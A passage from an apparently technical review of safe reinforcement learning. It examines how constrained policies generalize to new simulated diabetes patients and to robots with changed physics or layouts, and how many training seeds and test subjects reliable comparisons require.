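| Algorithm | Time in Range, training patient (%) | Time in Range, new patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk Index, training patient | Risk Index, new patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28 ± 2.22 | 76.73 ± 3.98 | −10.55 | 4.09 ± 0.65 | 5.72 ± 1.02 | +1.62 |
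| CUP | 89.36 ± 3.12 | 77.70 ± 4.90 | −11.66 | 3.27 ± 0.79 | 5.88 ± 1.42 | +2.61 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08 ± 0.44 | 75.42 ± 0.38 | −12.66 | 3.50 ± 0.14 | 6.27 ± 0.20 | +2.77 |
| CRPO | 84.94 ± 4.26 | 74.50 ± 2.27 | −10.45 | 4.12 ± 0.76 | 6.14 ± 0.53 | +2.03 |
| PCPO | 36.74 ± 1.84 | 38.75 ± 0.52 | +2.01 | 20.34 ± 0.33 | 19.97 ± 0.33 | −0.37 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29 ± 4.06 | 75.20 ± 2.63 | −10.09 | 4.07 ± 0.95 | 6.23 ± 0.58 | +2.16 |
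| RCPO | 82.98 ± 6.12 | 74.09 ± 2.77 | −8.89 | 4.70 ± 1.51 | 6.40 ± 0.62 | +1.70 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79 ± 4.65 | 74.43 ± 2.38 | −8.37 | 4.80 ± 0.88 | 6.60 ± 0.39 | +1.79 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of Time in Range on new patients, which means two to three more hours a day outside the healthy range. Kwon and colleagues mention a Time in Range above 80% and a Risk Index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. The averages of all seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patients but neither on the new patients.

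In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues say that Time in Range fell by more than 10%, and the paper uses similar wording. This is correct for all seven algorithms if the loss is measured as a share of the training score, although only just for TRPO-Lagrangian, which fell 10.1%, from 82.79 to 74.43. It is wrong in percentage points for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which lost 8.89 and 8.37 points.

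PCPO, the projection method from 2020, is the only algorithm whose results improved, but on average its policies kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for both training and new patients. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to failed training. Its tests also took about 2 seconds to compute, compared with roughly 10 for the other algorithms. This suggests that many of its tests ended early, because the simulator stops an episode when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL.

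Among the other seven, the size of the gap is a poor guide to which policy to use. CUP lost the second-most Time in Range but still scored highest on the new patients. TRPO-Lagrangian lost the least, mostly because its training score was the lowest, and it had the worst Risk Index of the seven on the new patients.

An appendix divides the results on new patients by therapy setting and counts low and high glucose events separately. These are the ranges for the seven algorithms other than PCPO.

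| Setting | Time in Range (%) | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | 74.4–81.7 | 7.8–13.4 | 0.3–5.4 |
| Type 2 with pump | 72.2–82.3 | 6.2–12.1 | 0.9–4.4 |
| Type 2 without pump | 72.9–82.0 | 10.2–20.8 | 0.1–1.6 |

Low blood sugar was more frequent than high blood sugar for all seven algorithms in every setting. When the policies erred, they mostly gave new patients too much insulin or too little food, which is more dangerous than the reverse. Kwon and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the training patients, so it is unclear how many of these lows were caused by switching to new patients.

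Performance fell less when patients behaved differently than when their physiology differed. In a further experiment, patients accepted only half of the recommendations. With the reported effect of the shield (the run-time safety component that Kwon and colleagues add) subtracted, the Time in Range of the seven competent algorithms was only 2.0 to 3.3 points lower than with full acceptance. This is probably because a policy can repeat an ignored recommendation five minutes later, but cannot detect that its doses are too large for a particular patient.

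### Checking the comparison

Errors that build up over several days are unlikely to explain the gap between training and test patients. Training episodes last one day and test episodes last seven, but an appendix describes performance on the training patients over seven days as well. Those scores must come from running the finished policies again rather than from the training log, which avoids the logging errors found in SafeOR-Gym. Because both groups were scored over seven days, the study does not measure the effect of longer episodes, which Kwon and colleagues list as a second kind of generalization. Measuring that effect would require one-day scores on the same clinical measures.

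The scores on new patients are uncertain because the main table and the appendix don't match. Averaging the appendix's results over the three therapy settings should reproduce the table's figures, but the averages are 0.2 to 3.7 points higher. For RCPO, the appendix gives 77.8% instead of 74.1%. Including the training patient by mistake would add only about one point, so it cannot explain the largest differences. With the appendix's figures, the seven algorithms lose between 5.2 and 11.5 points on new patients, and only CUP and FOCOPS lose more than 10. All seven also lose points with the table's figures.

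The breakdown also weakens the claim that every algorithm fails the two example requirements. In five of the 21 combinations of algorithm and setting, new patients averaged a Time in Range above 80% and a Risk Index below 5. CPO achieved this in both pump settings.

Kwon and colleagues write that the gap persists across diabetes types and age groups, but their published results do not establish this. The paper averages the scores on training patients over all settings and ages, so a reader can't calculate a separate gap for type 1 patients or for children. The only results it breaks down by age are the errors of the model that the shield uses to forecast glucose. For type 1 diabetes, the model's average error was 30.0 mg/dL in children, 16.3 in adolescents and 12.8 in adults. Children's glucose is evidently harder to predict, and a policy might make larger mistakes with them too, but forecast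 errors don't measure how well the policies transferred.

The constraint applied to the training cost, so it also matters how closely that cost tracks the clinical measures. Kwon and colleagues plot each policy's cost against its Risk Index on the training patients and find that lower cost goes with lower risk. The main text correctly calls this correlation positive, but the appendix calls it negative. They give no correlation coefficient for it. PCPO's Risk Index is more than four times that of any other algorithm, so this one failed method could account for much of the trend, and the link might be considerably weaker among the seven competent algorithms.

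The paper's tables also do not include the cost on new patients. The results show that clinical outcomes got worse, but not that any policy exceeded the cost limit of 100 a day it was trained under. "Violation" in the paper must therefore mean a failure to meet the clinical requirements.

### What training on a single patient cannot show

Kwon and colleagues conclude from these results that enforcing constraints during training has a structural limitation. Their experiment cannot support a conclusion that broad, because each training population had only one patient. The constraint $J_C(\pi;P_{\text{train}})\le d$ therefore limits the cost only for patient 01, and an algorithm can solve the training problem by fitting its doses as closely as possible to that patient.

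Training the same algorithms on many patients might have produced more careful doses that work for almost everyone, which would mean the gap came from the choice of training data. It might also have failed, because the policy can't tell patients apart and a dose low enough for the most sensitive patient could leave others with high glucose. That failure would suggest a limit on what this kind of training can achieve, though the cause could instead be the policy's lack of memory.

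Kwon and colleagues give two reasons for using one patient. Data on individual patients are scarce in practice, and training on a single patient is meant to make the policy learn general dynamics instead of memorizing many patients. The first reason fits poorly with 48 simulated years of experience, since a clinic that lacked data would have too few days of it as well as too few patients. The second is doubtful because training on one patient doesn't reward behavior that would help only other patients, so it doesn't encourage the policy to learn anything general about them.

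Training on more patients is feasible. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses 30 virtual patients from the same family of simulators, with 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing, and equal numbers of children, adolescents and adults in each group. There is also older evidence that insulin policies can carry over to new patients. *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2020) trained a network to imitate a controller that plans ahead with a model of the patient, and reports that the network could control different virtual patients and cope with a diet of larger and more frequent snacks. This is a reason to doubt that the gap is unavoidable, though it does not contradict the newer results, because imitating a planner is a different task from constrained reinforcement learning.

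A separate problem is that all eight algorithms trained on the same three patients, patient 01 from each age group. If these patients are easier to treat than most of their group, every competent algorithm will score lower on the other patients, even if its policy transfers perfectly. The agreement between seven algorithms does not rule out this explanation, because they share the same training patients.

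No policy in the study was trained on the test patients, so we can't tell how much of the loss in performance comes from poor transfer and how much from the new patients being harder to control. With the shield attached, the CPO policies for type 2 patients with a pump reached a Time in Range of 95% on new patients. Good control of those patients is therefore possible, which is evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole loss. The evidence is weaker for type 2 patients without a pump, where the same combination reached 80%. PCPO did slightly better on new patients, but this is hardly informative because its main problem was high glucose, while the competent policies mostly caused low glucose.

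### Experiments that would settle the open questions

The narrower finding holds up. Seven constrained algorithms did well on simulated patient 01 but worse, on average, on nine other simulated patients over the same length of time. A good score on patient 01 is therefore not enough to show that a policy is safe for other patients. Several more experiments would show how far the finding extends.

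| Open question | Additional experiment |
|---|---|
| Does training on more patients close the gap? | Train on 18 of the 30 patients for the same 5 million steps and test on patients held out from training and tuning |
| Are the new patients harder to treat? | Train a reference policy on each of them |
| Does the result depend on patient 01? | Repeat the experiment with a different training patient |
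| Do the policies exceed their cost limit on new patients? | Report the average daily cost for each patient |
| Does the constraint affect transfer at all? | Add PPO without a constraint |
| How much of the task needs learning? | Add a standard dosing rule, and a policy that never recommends anything |

Unconstrained PPO matters more here than in most benchmarks because the reward already favors low clinical risk. A policy that ignores the constraint might keep its cost under 100 anyway. If so, the limit would not be binding, and the eight algorithms would differ mainly in how they maximize reward. The gap would still be real, but it would be a finding about reinforcement learning in general rather than about safety constraints.

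One larger experiment could answer both the question about difficulty and the one about patient 01. For each combination of age group and therapy setting, researchers would train a policy on each of the ten patients and test it on all ten, giving a ten-by-ten table. The diagonal shows how well the algorithm does on a patient it trained on, and therefore how hard each patient is. The other cells show how well each policy does on patients it did not train on. For a single algorithm with three seeds, this takes 270 training runs instead of 27, so researchers could start with one or two algorithms.

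Fine-tuning could reduce the amount of data needed from each target patient to train the reference policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) compares policies trained from scratch for each patient with policies first trained on one patient of the same age group and then fine-tuned on the target patient. The fine-tuned policies performed well with far less data from the target patient. However, fine-tuning also changed the reward by removing the penalty for episodes that end early and adding a constant to every reward. A reference policy for the new benchmark would have to keep the original reward, cost and limit, since otherwise a difference in scores could come from the changed objective.

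The experiment with many training patients should include two versions of the policy, one without memory, like the current policies, and one that receives the past day or two of readings and doses. If only the version with memory did well on new patients, the main obstacle would be that the current policies cannot identify the patient they are treating. If both did well, the gap in the original study would come mostly from training on one patient.

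## Testing robots under changed mass, friction and layout

Simulated patients differ in many constants at once, so the diabetes benchmark can't show which difference made a policy less safe. A robot simulator allows a more controlled test, the *parameter sweep*. Researchers train a policy at the robot's normal, or *nominal*, mass and friction, freeze it, and measure its cost at many other settings. Sweeping one parameter gives a curve, and sweeping two gives a grid. Either shows how far the parameters can move from their nominal values before the policy exceeds its cost limit.

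Mass and friction determine how far a robot slides. If friction acts as a drag proportional to speed, a coasting robot travels a distance proportional to its mass divided by its friction. At 1.5 times the nominal mass and half the nominal friction, it slides three times as far from the same speed. A robot trained to stop just short of a hazard will then slide into it.

### From new obstacles to worst-case physics

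Early work changed the surroundings but not the physics. In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) trained camera-equipped robots to travel down a hallway blocked by walls, then replaced the walls with poles or moving simulated people. They mainly studied robots that keep learning after the change, but they also tested frozen policies. The policies they trained directly in the new hallways can serve as references. The cost limit was 0.01 per step, or 10 over a full 1,000-step episode.

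| Robot and new obstacles | Cost, frozen policy from the walls | Cost, policy trained on the new obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, poles | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Point robot, people | 5.5 | 16 |
| Four-legged robot, poles | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Four-legged robot, people | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Three of the four transfers stayed within the limit. In the fourth, which had a cost of 1,000, the robot was touching a pole at practically every step. Knight and Achiam mention that a transferred robot can get stuck between poles, which would explain the high cost. The hallway with poles isn't hard in itself. The reference policy had a cost of only 0.4 there, so almost all of the 1,000 is transfer loss. Their summary that transferred agents do nearly as well as agents trained from scratch doesn't fit this case.

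In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues froze a constrained policy and changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of a walking robot's thigh. The further the property moved from its nominal value, the more the policy exceeded its constraint limit and the lower its return fell.

They then looked for policies that would resist such changes. With $p$ for the physics and $U$ for a set of possible physics, called the *uncertainty set*, the problem becomes

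$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in U} J_R(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in U} J_C(\pi,p)\le d.$$

The robot acts only in the nominal simulator. At each step, the program also computes where the same action would have led under the other physics in $U$, and training uses the worst of these outcomes. Each uncertainty set had three values of one property, and the test used nine or ten held-out values. Averaged over six tasks, the overshoot was 0.18 for the ordinary constrained algorithm D4PG and 0.17 for a version that considered the worst case for reward only. It fell to 0.11 with the worst case for cost only and to 0.10 with both, so most of the safety benefit came from considering the worst case for cost. Even an overshoot of 0.10 is far from safe, because the limit was only 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks.

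*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem and adds a guarantee. Its projection method uses the worst-case physics for both reward and cost, with a proven bound on how far each update can break the worst-case constraint. Smaller updates give a smaller bound, apart from an error in estimating the worst-case physics. Both studies let the worst case differ for every state and action, so the uncertainty set includes a robot whose mass changes from one step to the next. A policy that is safe across this set is also safe at every fixed mass in it, but may be more cautious than any real robot requires. Mankowitz and colleagues saw signs of this on one task, where their robust policies stayed well below the cost limit.

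Sun and colleagues' tests provide less evidence about robots. Three used small problems with a finite number of states, and in one, even an algorithm that ignores the constraint satisfied it, so the limit was not binding. The fourth used a simulated robot and disturbed its environment with random noise. Their policy met the constraint and earned more reward than two ordinary constrained algorithms. But random noise doesn't correspond to a specific increase in weight or decrease in friction, so the result doesn't show how much extra weight the policy could tolerate.

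### A grid of 64 robots

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a full sweep over two parameters. They trained the simple point robot from Safety-Gymnasium without a goal, giving it reward for covering distance and cost for hitting things. They call the trained agent a *guide* because it later helps a second agent learn. Task 1 has one hazard in the center, task 2 has five hazards that change position, and task 3 has eight hazards and eight movable vases. Hitting the walls around the arena also incurs cost.

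To prepare the guide for unfamiliar physics, Zubia and colleagues disturbed its actions during training. The robot executed

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\pi}+\alpha z,$$

where $a_\pi$ is the action that the policy chose and $z$ is random noise. In a second version, an adversary that learns to increase the cost chooses $z$. The idea is that a change in mass or friction makes an action turn out differently than intended, as a disturbance does. A third method rewarded the guide for keeping its actions random.

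The test grid combines eight masses with eight frictions, each spaced evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. The table compares the guide trained without noise with the one trained with $\alpha=0.29$. Each entry gives the cost in the worst of the 64 conditions, the average cost over the worst tenth, and the average cost over all 64.

| Task | Cost limit | No noise | Noise of 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
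| 1 | 5 | 805.1 / 780.2 / 316.7 | 3.2 / 1.1 / 0.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 862.6 / 856.2 / 268.6 | 95.7 / 59.7 / 18.1 |
| 3 | 25 | 536.9 / 457.9 / 89.3 | 859.0 / 754.0 / 168.2 |

In task 1, the guide failed badly without noise but met the limit with it under every combination of mass and friction. In task 2, noise cut the worst cost by almost 90%, but the guide still exceeded the limit on average. In task 3, noise made all three figures worse.

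Zubia and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about noise from their tables, such as that it helps in simple layouts and hurts in crowded ones. The tables cover a single batch of trained guides, so they can show that one guide is more robust than another, but not that one noise level is better. Training again with the same noise might give a very different guide.

The paper's tables suggest how much guides can differ even without the disturbance under study. For each task, they list two guides with a disturbance weight of zero, one alongside the noise experiments and one alongside the experiments with random actions. The worst-case costs of these two guides are 805.1 and 147.4 in task 1, and 536.9 and 892.7 in task 3. The two guides may differ in some other setting. In task 3, their costs are further apart than those of the guides with and without noise in the table above.

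The conclusion depends on which of the two undisturbed guides is used as the baseline. For each task, twelve guides were trained with random or adversarial disturbances. Compared with the first undisturbed guide, eight of the twelve had a lower worst-case cost in task 1 and seven did in task 3. Compared with the second, four did in task 1 and all twelve did in task 3. It is plausible that disturbances tend to lower worst-case cost, especially since all twelve guides beat the first baseline in task 2. The apparent harm in task 3 could easily be chance.

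No guide in task 2 or task 3 met its cost limit, even on average over the grid. Most guides had learned to stay safe at the nominal physics, so the safety generalization gap must be large. It can't be calculated exactly from the sweep, because the eight evenly spaced values from 0.5 to 1.5 skip the nominal value of 1.0; the nearest are about 0.93 and 1.07. Including the nominal condition in the grid as a control would have made the gap measurable.

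### What the average, the tail and the worst case reveal

The *average* estimates a robot's expected cost if every combination of mass and friction on the grid is equally likely. The *worst case* shows whether the policy meets its limit in every tested condition, but it is the least reliable of the three summaries because the highest of 64 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Zubia and colleagues therefore added the *worst-tenth average*, which still focuses on the bad conditions but depends less on any single one.

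Two of their guides for task 1 rank differently depending on the summary.

| Guide | Worst case | Worst-tenth average | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, weight 0.17 | 484.0 | 367.2 | 87.7 |
| Reward for random actions, weight 0.001 | 594.2 | 139.0 | 13.2 |

The second guide has the higher worst-case cost but is much safer in most conditions. Its costs over all 64 conditions in the grid sum to about 64 × 13.2 = 845. The worst tenth, six conditions, accounts for about 6 × 139 = 834 of that, and a single condition accounts for 594. The guide incurred almost no cost in the other 58 conditions. The first guide's failures are spread over more of the grid. An engineer could make the second guide usable by ruling out a few combinations of mass and friction, which would be harder with the first.

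All three numbers summarize costs across conditions, after the cost in each condition has been averaged over episodes. The worst-tenth average therefore differs from the tail cost over episodes defined earlier. A guide with an average cost of 4 in every condition would pass a limit of 5 on all three numbers, even if one episode in a hundred had a cost of 400.

Whether a policy passes can depend on where the grid ends. The second guide averages 13.2, above the limit of 5, but without its worst condition the average over the remaining 63 is about 4.0, which would pass. If that condition is at a corner of the grid, a researcher who tested a slightly narrower range would have reported that the policy was safe. A wider range would probably have made the guide look worse, and each result would be accurate for the range of robots tested.

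The held-out values of Mankowitz and colleagues have a similar problem. Of their 55 test values, 16 lie inside the training range and 39 outside it, so their average overshoot mixes interpolation with extrapolation. The mix also varies by task. Four of the nine test values for pole mass are inside the training range, while the walker was trained with torso lengths of 0.30 to 0.34 and tested only on lengths between 0.42 and 0.57. Mankowitz and colleagues chose these values by hand, which they describe as common practice because practitioners often know which variations to expect.

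That knowledge should set the limits of the test range. If a delivery robot weighs 20 kg and carries up to 10 kg, its mass can vary from 1.0 to 1.5 times nominal, so a failure at 0.5 times nominal is irrelevant. Combinations of extreme values need the same scrutiny, because a full grid counts a heavy robot on a slippery floor as much as any other combination. Publishing the cost in every cell, as Zubia and colleagues do with heatmaps, lets readers apply their own limits.

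### A robust guide can be a poor teacher

The sweep tests a frozen guide. Zubia and colleagues also wanted to know whether the guide could keep a new agent, the *student*, safe while it learned to reach a goal under changed physics. In each episode the student acts until it first incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. They measure the benefit by the *safety jump-start*, which compares the cost of the first round of training with the cost for a student learning from scratch:

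$$\text{safety jump-start}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C_{\text{guided}}-C_{\text{scratch}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}}\right].$$

Any cost below the limit $d$ counts as $d$, so going further below it earns no extra credit. Negative values are good. If a student starting from scratch has a cost of 400 and a guided one has 100, the jump-start is −75%. Zubia and colleagues describe −100% as a fully safe transfer, although the formula can only approach that value. For example, with a limit of 8 and a cost of 400 from scratch, the best possible score is −98%.

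The guide trained with noise of 0.29 in task 1 never had a cost above 3.2 on the grid. With one type of student, however, its worst-case jump-start was +195%, meaning that the guided student incurred almost three times the cost of a student with no guide in that condition. Averaged over the grid, the same pairing reduced cost by 19%.

Zubia and colleagues point out that a policy that does nothing is safe almost everywhere but teaches nothing, and that a guide that takes more risks may sometimes be more useful. The handover may be another reason, because the guide takes over only after something has gone wrong, perhaps with the robot moving fast inside a hazard. A guide that learned to stay away from hazards may have little practice at getting out of them. The sweep starts the guide from ordinary positions, so it doesn't test this skill.

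The type of student mattered even more than the guide. With students that draw their actions from a probability distribution, all 42 reported worst-case jump-starts were positive, so every guide made the first round more dangerous in at least one condition. With students that always choose the same action in a given state, apart from added exploration noise, 40 of the 42 were negative. The second type of student may be easy to improve on because it is very unsafe when it learns from scratch.

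A relative measure can also make the wrong condition look worst. A rise in cost from 40 to 118 gives a jump-start of +195%, while a fall from 800 to 400 gives −50%, although the second student is far less safe. Reporting the guided student's cost next to the jump-start would prevent this confusion.

Robust guides can still help under difficult physics. Zubia and colleagues fully trained a student in task 2 with 1.5 times the nominal mass and half the friction, which looked like the hardest setting for the average guide. With the guide trained under noise of 0.29, the jump-start was close to −100%, and the student began with a much higher return than a student with an ordinary guide.

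### Disturbing what the robot senses and does

The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond changes in mass and friction. It has more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb any stage of the robot's interaction with its environment. They can add errors to the observations or rewards the agent receives, alter its actions before the robot executes them, or change the environment's dynamics, for example through gravity, wind or the length of a leg. The disturbances may be random or come from an adversary, which can be a language model, and they can occur at every step or only occasionally, during training or only in testing.

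A disturbance tests transfer only if it was absent from training. Gu and colleagues added noise to the observations and actions of a PPO agent controlling the HalfCheetah robot. The agent's reward fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell more steeply when training had not included the noise.

The safe reinforcement learning experiments compared CRPO with PCRPO, a later variant that adds a projection, on a two-legged walker. Noise in the actions or in the observed cost quickly degraded CRPO's performance. PCRPO was more robust and sometimes performed better with the noise than without it. Stronger noise in the observations reduced the reward of both algorithms.

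All of these safe tasks included the disturbance during training, so they measure how well the algorithms learn in noisy conditions but not the safety generalization gap. Noise in the cost signal could not affect most frozen policies, because they don't receive the cost as an input. Knight and Achiam's robots did receive the latest cost, and learned to step back after a collision. The benchmark doesn't train a constrained policy normally and then test it under altered dynamics, but its software supports this.

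### Narrower passages and new shapes

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) also tests changed layouts, but with a more realistic robot, a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2. Cinun and Hu trained it to cross five maps with round obstacles. Their method adds a filter that checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop without a collision, and changes the command if it could not. They then tested the policies, without further training, on three new maps. The first has more obstacles and swaps the start and goal areas, the second has narrower passages, and the third has even narrower passages and obstacles of different sizes, including a square one.

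The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. Every method except plain SAC used its safety filter during these tests. The CBF-RL and CBF-CF filters check only whether the robot is currently safe. The backup filter makes the same braking check as SAFTER but finds the corrected command by numerical optimization.

| Method | Training maps | First new map | Second new map | Third new map |
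|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Nav | 8.8 | 6.2 | 49.4 | 100.0 |
| CBF-RL | 9.3 | 25.2 | 36.6 | 53.6 |
| CBF-CF | 8.0 | 31.0 | 51.6 | 66.2 |
| Backup filter with optimization | not reported | 0.6 | 25.0 | 32.6 |
| SAFTER | 0.3 | 1.2 | 11.4 | 38.6 |
| Plain SAC | not reported | 65.8 | 79.2 | 82.6 |

SEA-Nav, CBF-RL and CBF-CF had similar failure rates on the training maps (8.0% to 9.3%), but on the third new map their rates ranged from 53.6% to 100%. Neither the training results nor SEA-Nav's result on the first new map, which was slightly better than in training, predicted this difference. SEA-Nav would have ranked well ahead of the other two on a benchmark with only one mild change.

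SAFTER transferred much better than those three methods, but its failure rate still rose from 0.3% to 38.6%. Cinun and Hu write that it outperformed the baselines on all three new maps, but the backup filter with optimization failed less often on the first and third. Both SAFTER and the backup filter check whether the robot can still stop, and this check seems to account for most of their advantage over those three methods.

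The failure rate also depends on how the policy learns to work with the filter. During training, SAFTER calculates how the filter's corrections depend on the policy's commands and uses this to adjust the policy. Cinun and Hu trained a version without this step but with the same filter at run time. Its failure rate was 10.2% on the first new map and 93.8% on the third.

Each degree of change is tested on only one map, and the third map differs from the training maps in several ways at once, so the results can't show whether the square obstacle or the tight gaps caused the failures. Narrowing the passages a few centimeters at a time while keeping the shapes fixed could separate the two. A reference policy trained on the third map, like those of Knight and Achiam, would show how much of the performance loss comes from transfer and how much from the map's difficulty.

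## How many runs and how many test subjects a comparison needs

In the insulin benchmark, Kwon and colleagues trained each policy with three seeds and tested it on nine new patients. Nine other patients or three other seeds would have given different scores, and a reader needs to know how different they could have been before ranking algorithms or calling a policy safe.

### Seeds, test conditions and episodes

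A test score varies for three reasons. First, training the same algorithm with a different seed produces a different policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares these policies to lab rats of one breed, which differ at birth and then have different experiences. Second, test conditions differ, since some patients are harder to treat than others. Third, the same policy's score on the same patient varies because meals and sensor errors change from episode to episode.

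Suppose researchers train $S$ policies and test each on the same $P$ patients for $E$ episodes. If the three sources act independently, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{patient}}^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S\,P\,E},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation due to one source. Only the last term contains $E$. More episodes give a more precise score for these patients, but they add no information about anyone else.

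The table uses invented standard deviations for Time in Range: 4 points between seeds, 12 between patients and 6 between episodes. The standard error is the square root of the variance above.

| Training runs | Patients | Episodes per policy and patient | Total test episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 27 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,000 | 27,000 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 4.2 |
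| 3 | 59 | 1 | 177 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 59 | 1 | 590 | 2.0 |

Running a thousand times as many episodes barely reduces the error, but testing on 59 patients reduces it by about 40% with only 150 extra episodes and no extra training.

Kwon and colleagues report that FOCOPS scored 75.42 ± 0.38 on new patients. The 0.38 measures only how much three policies, trained with different seeds, differed on the same patients. It would be just as small if those patients were unusually easy to treat. All three policies were also trained on the same single patient per age group, so the 0.38 leaves out the effect of which patient was used for training.

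One of their tables reports a spread of ±0.00 on all three clinical measures for CRPO with a shield in type 2 patients without a pump. This entry probably comes from a single run, because independent runs are unlikely to agree to two decimal places in a simulator with random meals and sensor noise.

### How many training runs

The usual way to express uncertainty about an average over $n$ runs is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For roughly bell-shaped scores with standard deviation $s$, the interval is

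$$\bar M\pm t_n\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The multiplier $t_n$ is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. It is larger for few runs because a standard deviation estimated from three numbers is unreliable. If the ± values in the insulin table are standard deviations, the intervals for CUP and CPO extend about 12 and 10 points on either side, so CUP's one-point lead on new patients is very weak evidence that it performs better.

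Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly such intervals narrow in CRAX as seeds are added. They trained each of their eight methods with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest level, and expressed the half-width of the interval as a percentage of the average score. Averaged over all methods and tasks and over both reward and cost, the half-width was 90% at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. They judged the gains from using more than five seeds to be small on most tasks, but used ten for their main results. At ten, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle and about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

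The half-width keeps shrinking after five runs, though, falling by another 42% between five and ten runs if the spread between runs stays the same. The percentages also depend on the size of the average. Spider Lift reached 382% at two seeds, and some methods earn almost no reward there, so even a small absolute spread is a large percentage of their average.

On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to produce similar results, while results varied more across the next 17. A reader could not have detected this from the first three runs alone.

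CRAX's tuning experiments used three seeds on three tasks, including Reacher Reach and Point Push. They included the default settings, which the main results also used, but with ten seeds. Both ran for 500 million steps. The table compares the rewards from the three-seed and ten-seed runs.

| Method | Point Goal, 3 / 10 seeds | Point Push, 3 / 10 seeds | Reacher Reach, 3 / 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
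| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.5 / 34.3 | 32.1 / 26.6 | 56.8 / 100.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, damped | 34.6 / 34.0 | 20.8 / 17.2 | 67.9 / 89.4 |
| Sauté RL | 34.6 / 33.9 | 16.6 / 41.7 | 24.8 / 176.6 |
| P3O | 34.5 / 33.6 | 47.9 / 47.7 | 31.4 / 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 37.2 | 52.8 / 64.3 | 120.7 / 149.4 |

The two sets of runs agree on Point Goal, but on Reacher Reach they differ by a factor of three for P3O and seven for Sauté RL. All five methods scored lower on Reacher Reach with three seeds, so an unreported difference in set-up may have contributed. P3O's score on that task rose from 28.9 to 116.4 with a lower clip value, but this is weaker evidence that the lower value helps than it seemed, because ten runs at the default value averaged 98.6 after longer training.

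Researchers had raised the problem of too few runs well before CRAX. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how the number of seeds affects the chance of a wrong conclusion when comparing two algorithms. Their follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compared statistical tests by how often they give false positives and how often they detect real differences.

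Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reached a more pessimistic figure than CRAX in the most influential study of the problem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew smaller sets of runs from the results. The median score across games, the usual summary in that benchmark, needed 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty was acceptable. They also compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

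These results don't contradict CRAX's, because the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference one wants to detect. On the second level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned 73.3 and PPO-Lagrangian 16.7, so a few runs are enough to tell them apart. On the first level, PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 and its damped version 34.0. Finding out which of those two is better would probably take more runs than is practical, and such a small difference wouldn't matter much.

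Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. For safety, however, the worst runs are often the ones that matter. If eight of ten policies have a cost of 20 and two have a cost of 400, the mean cost is 96 and the interquartile mean is 20.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 5% of the runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, failed badly on a task called PuddleWorld. Ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. The paper therefore suggests a tolerance interval when individual behavior matters. This interval estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of the policies an algorithm produces, which an engineer who will install one policy needs to know. A confidence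 interval doesn't provide that range because it shrinks toward the average as runs accumulate.

### What nine safe patients can show

Rare failures are an even bigger problem with patients, because benchmarks usually have so few. Suppose that a policy is safe for all nine test patients, and let $p$ be the share of the whole population for whom it is unsafe. If the nine are a random sample, the probability of seeing no unsafe patient is $(1-p)^9$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

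$$(1-p)^9=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/9}\approx 0.28.$$

A policy that is safe for all nine patients tested could therefore still be unsafe for more than a quarter of the population. For larger samples, the bound is close to $3/n$. The table shows how many patients a stricter bound requires.

| Upper bound on the unsafe share | Patients needed if none is unsafe | Patients needed if one is unsafe |
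|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
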